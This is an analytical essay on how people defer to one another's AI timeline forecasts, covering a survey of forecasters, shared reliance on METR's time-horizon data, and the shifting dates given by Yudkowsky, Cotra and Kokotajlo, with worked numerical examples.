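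Other sources got less weight than Clarke had expected, including Metaculus and the large surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Clarke thought this was right, because many of the researchers gave inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job. That is a fair reason not to rely on any one of them, though an average of many researchers would at least include people outside the forums' usual circle. Another forum user, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the research organisation Epoch had weighted similar sources differently, giving more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, and less to Cotra.

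The survey asked only for names, so it can't show how many people chose Cotra because she seemed to have thought about the question most, or how much weight they gave her. Someone who had adopted her whole distribution would have given the same answer as someone who had moved their own estimate a year towards hers.

The survey also didn't ask whom people ignored. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Clarke's original post, thought this could matter as much. He described "anti-deference", in which people reject certain experts' claims because they conflict with their community's usual view. If Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sceptical of current AI methods, says that these systems can't lead to general intelligence, some people may become more confident that it is coming soon. That would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to say this when it was false than when it was true. Miller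 also named fields that people interested in timelines tended to neglect, such as the history of technology and electrical engineering.

### How many people really have their own view?

Anyone could answer the survey, so its 91 respondents probably weren't typical even of forum users. People with a view of their own may have been keener to take part. Clarke had expected fewer respondents to name themselves, and suggested that some did so because having an "inside view" (roughly, an independent impression) is cool. A commenter added that people might do this even anonymously, since they may not like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. If so, the survey may not show whom people actually defer to.

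One respondent later described how this could happen. They couldn't remember whether "inside view" had been among the answers, but thought it likely. In fact, they had been confused, had disagreed with some of other people's methods, had weighted other people's forecasts in an unprincipled way, and had some strong intuitions about AI progress. Those intuitions came at least as much from spending time with a group and picking up its beliefs as from looking at evidence. Cotra had said 2040 or 2050, and Kokotajlo had said five or seven years. The respondent felt that both forecasts had "trickled down", though they would have given either one less weight if they had been seeing it for the first time.

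Clarke acknowledged that the survey was vague about how much work someone must do on an argument before the resulting view counts as their own, so respondents may have drawn the line in very different places. If some of those who named themselves had absorbed Cotra's or Kokotajlo's dates in the way this person described, there was more deference than the survey recorded. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named most often.

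The survey couldn't check that, because Clarke asked respondents whom they deferred to but didn't ask the people they named the same question. Emrik had hoped the survey would catch some "deference cycles", but to find one, Clarke would have needed answers with names attached from the forecasters at the top of the list.

### Whom the forecasters follow

Some well-known forecasters have since said publicly whom they defer to. Around the end of 2024, Cotra commented on a timelines discussion she had joined the year before. She wrote that she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and to engineers like him at Redwood and METR. She thought they understood the important arguments about as deeply as she did and had much more hands-on experience of what the best AI systems could do, whereas she still didn't use AI regularly in her own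 work.

People who deferred to Cotra because she seemed to have thought most about the question would have found her deferring to someone else for a different reason. She also considered deferring to employees of AI companies, who she thought had the most hands-on experience. But they seemed to her less rigorous about the arguments, and some had wrongly predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive between 2020 and 2025, as one would expect from their incentives and social surroundings. Another commenter doubted that these employees had the most experience, because most of them don't spend their time trying to get as much work as possible out of current AI systems.

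She deferred only partly. Her main stated reason for expecting transformative AI sooner was that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. She had her own evidence for this, since she had helped fund tests of AI on such tasks. She had expected AI to be about halfway to solving them by the end of 2024, but it was much further along.

On one narrower question she relied on other people more. AI agents were still useless to her for things like booking flights and shopping, and she couldn't tell whether this meant that impressive test results wouldn't carry over to the real world. She wrote that she was largely deferring to the consensus in her social circle that this wasn't a big deal. That seems riskier than deferring to Greenblatt, because she could say what he knew that she didn't. A consensus among friends may come from only two or three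 of them, and some may hold the view because they think she does.

In a later interview with Cotra, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced her as very influential in AI circles for her work on timelines, among other things. Someone who still follows her may therefore be following Greenblatt without knowing it, while someone who copied her date in 2022 and never checked again is no longer following either of them.

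In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines, but where its members disagree he prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He gives three reasons. He agrees with Lifland's general outlook more often in conversation. Kokotajlo's dates seem to depend on a long argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the invention of better algorithms, which Alexander can't entirely follow. He also admits to "cowardly Outside View reasons", by which he seems to mean that a later date is a safer bet for someone who can't settle the argument.

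Alexander is choosing between two experts mainly by how much sense their reasoning makes to him. That is better than choosing by reputation, but as Nguyen described, people tend to agree most with guides who share their mistakes. Not being able to follow Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason to give it less weight, but a much weaker reason to think it wrong.

A forecast published by a group can also represent one person's view. In the discussion under Ord's essay, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors explained that *AI 2027* used that year because it was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the scenario was meant to represent his view rather than a compromise. The others found 2027 plausible enough to help, but at least one of them had a later median. A reader who counts each co-author as separate support for 2027 is counting Kokotajlo's forecast several times.

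### Chains and a possible loop

Greenblatt, the commenter under Ord's essay, gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research and development within five years and about 25% within two and a half. He couldn't fully separate his own view from other people's, but he thought that deferring to other experts changed these figures little.

Together these statements give the following links.

| Who | Whose view or data they use | Kind of link |
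|---|---|---|
| Many survey respondents, 2022 | Cotra, Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky | Deference |
| Cotra, around the end of 2024 | Greenblatt and engineers at METR and Redwood | Heavy deference, alongside her own evidence |
| Alexander, 2026 | The AI Futures Project, especially Lifland | Deference, with a choice between members |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Many people he has talked to | Slight deference |
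| Alexander and the AI Futures Project | METR's time horizons | Shared data |

The longest chain runs from the respondents who named Cotra, through Cotra, to Greenblatt. It would become a loop if Greenblatt deferred to Cotra, or to someone who follows her. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance and thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. But people who comment on a draft may just point out mistakes or suggest arguments. Greenblatt hasn't said that he changed a forecast because of Cotra's forecast, so a loop is possible but undocumented.

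If there were a loop, it might change the forecast itself very little. Suppose Ben's date is four-fifths Ana's and one-fifth his own, and Ana, not knowing this, gives his date a weight of 10%. Only 2% of her new date then comes from Ben's own thinking. Her date hardly moves, but she may feel surer of it because she believes an independent second opinion closely agrees with hers.

It is also unclear whether deference makes the community's timelines earlier or later overall. In an older exchange, a critic worried that early timelines might be spreading through information cascades. Kokotajlo replied that he thought cascades were making people's timelines later. He had once polled readers of one of his posts, and their independent impressions were notably earlier than their all-things-considered views. He also thought that people with early timelines often kept quiet about them, partly because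 the public finds such timelines crazy.

He called this weak evidence, and it is, because anyone whose own date is earlier than other people's will move later by deferring to them, and Kokotajlo's readers may well have had unusually early dates. Deferring also makes Greenblatt's median later, although it raises the probability he gives to very early dates. In a poll of people who expect AI late, deferring would probably make their dates earlier.

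### Shared data and shared interpretation

Forecasters can make the same mistake without deferring to one another if they rely on the same data. On AI timelines, the most likely source of such a mistake is METR's time horizon series, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. 80,000 Hours titled its interview with Beth Barnes, who runs METR, *The most important graph in AI right now*. Alexander cites the graph in his main argument for his dates, and the AI Futures Project extends the same trend, adjusting it in case progress speeds up.

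Alexander could therefore count METR's data twice, once when he looks at the graph and again when he defers to a group that has used it. *AI 2027* doesn't raise this problem, because it was almost finished before METR published the series. The scenario and the graph both pointed to fast progress, and their agreement was better evidence than it would have been if one had been based on the other.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The effect on a timeline is fairly small. Suppose the time horizon had risen from 7.5 minutes to 8 hours in two years, doubling every four months. Suppose also that Ben expects transformative AI when it reaches 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Before the correction, he would have expected transformative AI in 32 months. If METR cuts the latest estimate by 20% and leaves the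 first unchanged, the horizon is 6.4 hours and has been doubling every 4.2 months, so he should now expect transformative AI in about 35 months.

Everyone who extended the trend in this way would have forecast dates about three months too early, and comparing their dates wouldn't have revealed the error. A larger error could be hidden in the same way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the possibility that METR's tests underrate AI systems because the systems would perform better with better supporting software. If so, forecasts based on those tests would tend to be too late.

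Sharing data does much less harm than sharing an interpretation of it. Suppose many forecasters rely on METR's data, and errors in it would shift all their dates together, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Each forecaster then works out separately what the data imply for transformative AI, which adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 years. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 4/104, or about 0.04, and a large group can be worth up to 26 independent forecasters.

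Now suppose they have also talked so much about what the data imply that half the variance of that second error is common to everyone. The correlation rises to 54/104, or 0.52, and however many of them there are, together they are worth no more than two independent forecasters. So Alexander, Lifland and Kokotajlo can all look at the same graph without causing a serious problem. How far they have persuaded one another about what it means matters more, and is hard for an outsider to find out.

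### Saying where a date comes from

Clarke proposed that people who haven't had time to form a view say whom they are deferring to and how, instead of just saying "median 2040". Clarke also proposed that anyone who asks for a timeline ask how the other person arrived at it.

It can be hard to find out where people got their views on AI timelines. Gaensbauer spent a year asking people online, but most didn't reply, and others said only that they had heard a lot of people saying the same thing. The original source also gets lost if anyone along the way fails to pass it on. If each of three people in a chain names the source 70% of the time, the listener will learn who it was only about a third of the time.

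Emrik explained his AI timelines well, because a listener could tell which parts were arguments to check and which were other people's opinions. He had moved to later dates after reading Matthew Barnett's argument that economies reward specialised services more than all-purpose ones. He had moved to earlier dates partly because he had noticed some quick ways to improve AI, and partly because several people, including Yudkowsky, had told him it was coming soon. He also admitted that years earlier he had accepted the danger of AI mostly because Yudkowsky was so much smarter than him on the subject.

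Greenblatt's rule is to state numbers close to what he would believe without deferring to others. This helps anyone who wants to combine many forecasts, but it can mislead someone who wants only his best guess. His numbers also fall between his views with and without deference, so a listener doesn't know exactly what either view is. This hardly matters in his case because the difference is small.

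This rule doesn't require people to fully separate their own view from what they have heard, which they may be unable to do. The table again uses a hundred people like Ben, whose own dates have independent errors with a spread of 12 years, and who can all hear from Ana, whose spread is 6 years. It shows how the accuracy of their average reported date depends on how much weight each person's report gives to Ana's date.

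| Weight on Ana in each reported date | Mean squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1.4 |

If people cut Ana's share of what they report from 80% to 20%, the group gets nearly all the benefit of complete independence. But people can remove only the influence they know about. If they all believe they are reporting their own view but half of it is really Ana's, the error is still 9.4.

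Larsen goes further than Greenblatt. He thinks people should generally speak from their own understanding, without deferring at all, even though what they say will be right less often. In his view, constant deference produces fewer new ideas and more cascades. He also thinks it leaves people with vaguer and less justified beliefs than the people they defer to, because so much is lost when beliefs are passed on.

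A commenter who had defended superforecasters against Larsen agreed that cascades are bad but doubted that this would prevent them. The people around someone influence which objections they look for, what they find plausible at first and which facts they take seriously. Someone who has spent years among people expecting AI soon may sincerely argue from a model he built himself and still arrive at roughly their date. The survey respondent whose intuitions came from the group shows how this can happen. The commenter would rather people said more clearly which parts of their view are their own, and suggested that they argue from their own view but let other people's opinions have some influence on what they do.

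Larsen's rule also suits people who already have a model better than it suits newcomers. If a community respects only those who think for themselves, someone with no view has a reason to present a borrowed one as their own, and some survey respondents may already have done this. Clarke counts "I have no view" as a good answer, and it is more useful to a listener than a model put together hastily to avoid saying so.

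However, a date taken from someone else is hard to revise. Emrik called it "destructive" deference when someone discards his own model to adopt a better forecaster's number. This is another reason for Ben to keep his own date, even if he doesn't act on it.

Nobody has tested which of these rules works best. An experiment Mai proposed could be a start. Participants would give a probability, see someone else's, and then give their own again. Researchers would compare how far participants moved with how far they should move under a formal rule. Varying whether the other person was an expert in the field, an expert in something else or a layperson would show how much people respond to expertise. The same experiment could test whether people stop counting the other person's figure twice when they are told where it came from.

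In the meantime Ben can follow both Clarke's rule and Greenblatt's by giving more than one date. He could say: "My own reading gives 2045. Ana told me 2035 last month, and I trust her much more than myself, so I'm planning for 2037." Someone collecting independent forecasts can use the 2045, and someone who has already talked to Ana will know not to count her again. If Ana changes her mind, anyone who has heard Ben's answer can estimate his new planning date.

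## Three forecasters many people deferred to: Yudkowsky, Cotra and Kokotajlo

Suppose Ben skips the people who repeat others' dates and goes straight to the forecasters Clarke's respondents named most often. They have all worked on the question for years but have given very different answers.

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra et al., November 2023) is a dialogue that Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch wrote together in three hours. Each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. To make sure they were discussing the same thing, they all forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063).

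Ben can't choose among these dates by deferring to whoever has thought most, because nobody published a count of their hours. A count wouldn't help much anyway. If Kokotajlo had spent 900 hours and Cotra 800, the extra hundred would hardly justify choosing a date nine years earlier. Ben could combine the three medians instead, but the result would depend on the method, since their average is 19 years and the middle one is 13.

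He learns more from their reasons. Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from a model in which the main questions are how much computation it takes to train a capable enough AI and when companies will have that much. Kokotajlo thought it would take less computation than Cotra did, by a few factors of ten. Kokotajlo also thought AI would probably reach the milestone within the next few years, while companies could still get much more computation just by spending more. Cotra thought it would probably take longer, and that further growth in computation would then depend on speeding up the whole chip industry.

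Erdil gave only a 50% chance that a model like this would include all or most of what mattered. He thought he would agree with Cotra if he trusted it fully. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to such AI and expected a much longer wait. Suppose Cotra gave a 50% chance of arrival within 13 years and an 85% chance within 40, and Erdil gave a 15% chance within 40 years if the model was wrong. His median would then be 40 years, because half of 85% plus half of 15% is 50%. His doubts about the model would account for the whole 27-year gap between their medians.

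### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky is an obvious candidate for the person who has thought most about the risks of AI, though perhaps not about timelines. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time on these risks than anyone else. But he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on the subject, because Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology were often dramatic and overconfident.

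Two of these predictions clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Anyone who adopted the 2008 or 2010 estimate was wrong by well over a decade.

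Garfinkel's other examples are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights and very little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite its own code. When Hanson asked how large a jump he meant, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week, once the AI had developed nanotechnology. Garfinkel pointed out that AI progress since then had needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive when they had important gaps, and had never publicly taken his mixed record into account.

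Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, which limits what they can prove. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster makes 60 bold claims and gives each one a 90% chance. About six will be wrong, and a critic who lists only those six can make her look like a bad forecaster. The two failed predictions are less open to this objection than the others because Yudkowsky organised his early career around them. A person can do that with only a few beliefs, so a critic has few to pick from.

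After a long discussion of the post, Garfinkel wrote that he should have defended his main claim better or dropped it, since he had hardly explored how to weigh a mixed record against years of thought. He also wrote that he should have explained how he found the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and picked the cases that came to mind. In hindsight, he would have added caveats to the example about "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave, or left it out.

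But he still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some people are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly. He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people without a mixed record had never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, not for choosing exact probabilities, so originality mattered more than calibration. He also noted that the effective altruism community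 had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This shift is weaker evidence in Yudkowsky's favour if, as Garfinkel suspected, some of them moved because they deferred to him.

Ngo also argued that comparing track records favours people who defer. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, Ana's date had a mean squared error of 36. Ben's date, which gave hers four-fifths of the weight, had an error of 28.8. Anyone comparing their records would prefer Ben, and if enough people did, Ana would lose her audience to someone who relies on her. If she then stopped publishing, Ben's error would go back up to 144. Ngo worried about a vicious cycle in which people defer to people who defer, and those who say new things in public lose all influence.

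Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously, but it still needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%. Ben could likewise use Yudkowsky's arguments about timelines but take the date from someone else.

### Cotra: from 2050 to the early 2030s

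Cotra's 2020 report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and assumed that a transformative AI model would be of similar size. She used the way AI models had improved with size and data to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. Her estimate depended heavily on how long the model would have to work at a task before its performance could be scored, which could be a second or many hours. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chip prices would fall and company spending would grow.

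Suppose, for example, that training needs 10³⁰ operations. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training run would have cost $10 trillion. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as she roughly projected, the cost falls to $39 billion by 2040 even without better algorithms, and a company willing to spend that much could then train the model. Cotra repeated this kind of calculation for a wide range of assumptions and weighted the results.

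Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she said she used the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when transformative AI arrives, which could be earlier or later. When she published her draft, she asked readers not to share its charts widely on social media, because the numbers were still changing and might contain errors.

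One of the numbers was badly off. By August 2022 Cotra had concluded that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. In the example above, that correction alone would make the computation affordable about eight years earlier, though the effect is smaller if algorithms are also improving and spending is growing. People who had copied her 2050 forecast had also copied this mistake, and most of them had no way of noticing it.

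She moved her median to 2040 that month and more than doubled her probability for 2036, to 35%. She gave the price of computation less weight than other reasons, mainly that AI might transform the world without being able to do nearly everything a remote scientist does. Automating most of AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate everything else.

Cotra also described the social pressures on her forecast. For two years people had kept telling her that her dates were too late. Hardly anyone had told her they were too early, though most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have thought so. Most of her friends and colleagues already felt that AI was coming soon, and she thought her new median might be close to theirs. She also noticed pressure against a large revision, because it would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable.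 A newcomer who adopted her 2040 forecast may therefore have been partly adopting her circle's opinion.

In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra said she probably gave the most weight to the views of the researcher Carl Shulman, because he had most often been right when they disagreed. She also named Kokotajlo among a small group who had been more right than her in 2020 about how AI would develop and how fast. But she had expected better products by 2023 than companies had built, so she didn't think the forecasters who expected faster progress had been right about everything. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how eagerly companies would pursue the fastest route.

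Around the time she began deferring to Greenblatt, Cotra gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had put the chances at about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. The newer forecast was for a substantially weaker milestone, and the older one was for when training would become affordable, so the figures don't mean she now thought transformative AI five times as likely by those dates.

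By early 2026 Cotra expected AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything they can do remotely to arrive "probably in the early 2030s", as she told 80,000 Hours. She also reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 had overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. She had predicted that leading AI companies would be earning $17 billion a year by that December, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

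Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate for the end of 2026. Weeks later METR, where she now works, estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She had assumed two doublings a year, the long-run rate. Extending the faster trend since 2024 would have given about 43 hours.

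METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. Even so, someone who copied Cotra's 24 hours in January would by March have been using a number she no longer believed.

### Kokotajlo: towards 2027 and away from it

Kokotajlo's dates moved even further than Cotra's, and most of the change came early. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* shows his median for artificial general intelligence moving from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November of that year. The first two figures are rough conversions from the probabilities he gave for 2040. The third is for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome. That point could come before artificial general intelligence, so some of the apparent twenty-year jump during 2020 may come from the change of milestone.

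Kokotajlo had been using Cotra's work, but not her date. He apparently commented under her draft that it was the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and that everybody's forecasts should start from variations on it. He later recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. A critic objected that if the same framework could give either 2030 or 2050, the intuition must have come before the inputs. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round. Outsiders can't check that, but they can see which inputs he and Cotra disagreed about.

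Kokotajlo's median was 2029 in August 2021 and fell to 2027 in late 2022, around when he joined OpenAI. It stayed there until early 2025, when an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic helped persuade him to move it to 2028. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, but by the time it came out that April, his median was already a year later than the date in its title. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that everyone on the team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years. Kokotajlo's median then moved to the end of 2029 by August and to December 2030 by January 2026.

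Several newspapers that reported this change compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some also attributed dates calculated from Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo. Readers who deferred to Kokotajlo through a newspaper could therefore end up with a date he had never given.

Kokotajlo's dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's around mid-2029.

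After looking at new METR results, the two decided that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5. He had also been impressed by Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady 4 months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about 6 months. So perhaps a third of the change came from his revised view of what an automated coder needs rather than from evidence about the speed of progress.

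### An outsider checks the model

Part of the delay during 2025 followed criticism from someone who hadn't deferred. That June the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One target was the assumption, in one version of the model, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the total time is:

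| Doublings needed | Each takes 5 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 months | 36 months |
| 22 | 110 months | 45 months |
| No limit | Never finishes | 50 months |

The second row could describe an AI whose time horizon starts about a thousand times shorter than in the first. With steady doublings it needs another 50 months to catch up, but with accelerating doublings it needs only 9. Assuming accelerating doublings leads to an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today, so the forecast depends much less on the data than it seems to. A person can notice this without knowing when AI will arrive, and Ben could check the sums himself.

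Lifland and his colleagues accepted that their model needed corrections. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and evidence that AI was helping programmers less than expected. But he and his colleagues kept their broader conclusion that such AI could well arrive within several years, and they still expected progress to accelerate. In April 2026 they still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding.

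Lifland, who helped build the model, had never fully trusted its output. Its median date for an earlier milestone, a superhuman coder, was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he suspected that the model left things out. He later wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. A reader who copied the model's date would have missed his adjustment.

By August 2026 the group had gone further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which describes the time horizon method as having huge weaknesses, including strong disagreement about how much the doublings will speed up. It gives more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

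### Whom Kokotajlo follows

The August update also shows how much deference can matter inside one forecaster's model. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, meaning engineers worked twice as fast with AI, and that it would be about 20 when an automated coder arrived. In the simplest version of the model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so it has to double about 4.2 times to go from 1 to 19. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was longer.

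If each doubling takes 5 months, the automated coder arrives 21 months later, around May 2028. If each takes 3.6 months, it arrives 15 months later, near the end of 2027. His deference on this one input delayed the simple model's date by about six months.

Cotra had already begun deferring to Greenblatt, so her dates and Kokotajlo's now share a source, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020.

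Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting the automated coder, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave almost the same date. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is some reason for confidence, but he chose the inputs for all three forecasts. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

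The August forecasts gave slightly earlier dates than the April ones. The group also stated clearly for the first time that these forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A government that deliberately slowed AI down could make the real date much later without showing that the forecast was wrong.

### What a copier would have believed

The table shows the dates someone would have got by copying Cotra or Kokotajlo at different times.

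| When | Cotra | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | About 2050, transformative AI | 2030, point of no return |
| August 2022 | 2040, transformative AI | 2029, artificial general intelligence |
| November 2023 | 2036, 99% of remote jobs | 2027, 99% of remote jobs |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2031 or 2032, a weaker milestone than transformative AI | 2027, artificial general intelligence |
| Early 2026 | Early 2030s, better than top experts at remote work | December 2030, as good as top experts at cognitive tasks |

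Only the November 2023 dates are for exactly the same milestone, though the early 2026 dates are for similar ones. Even allowing for the differences between milestones, Cotra's forecasts moved much earlier. Someone who copied her 2050 date in 2020 and never checked again now has a date nearly twenty years later than hers. Someone who copied Kokotajlo's date in 2023 would be closer to his current one, but would have missed that his forecast shifted by more than three years and then moved part of the way back.

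None of the long-range dates in the table has been tested yet, so it is too early to conclude that Kokotajlo was the better person to follow. Cotra moved towards him, and her own verdict on 2020 supports that conclusion to some extent, but two forecasters can move closer together while both are wrong. If AI progress stalls, Erdil's 40 years may turn out to have been the best of the three forecasts in the dialogue.

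These cases are also weak evidence of how often deferring to a diligent forecaster works. This section covers Yudkowsky, Cotra and Kokotajlo because many people deferred to them, and they may have drawn attention partly because their forecasts were striking. Other people may have spent just as long on the question and published dull forecasts that nobody remembers. The three cases do show that people who have studied a question for years can still change their predicted dates and disagree with each other.

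The first test of the forecasts from the dialogue comes in November 2027, when Kokotajlo's four years end. He gave about a 50% chance that AI could replace 99% of those remote jobs by then. Suppose Cotra gave 10%. If AI can do it, the odds that Kokotajlo's forecast was the better guide should rise fivefold, but if it can't, they should shift towards Cotra by a factor of only 1.8.
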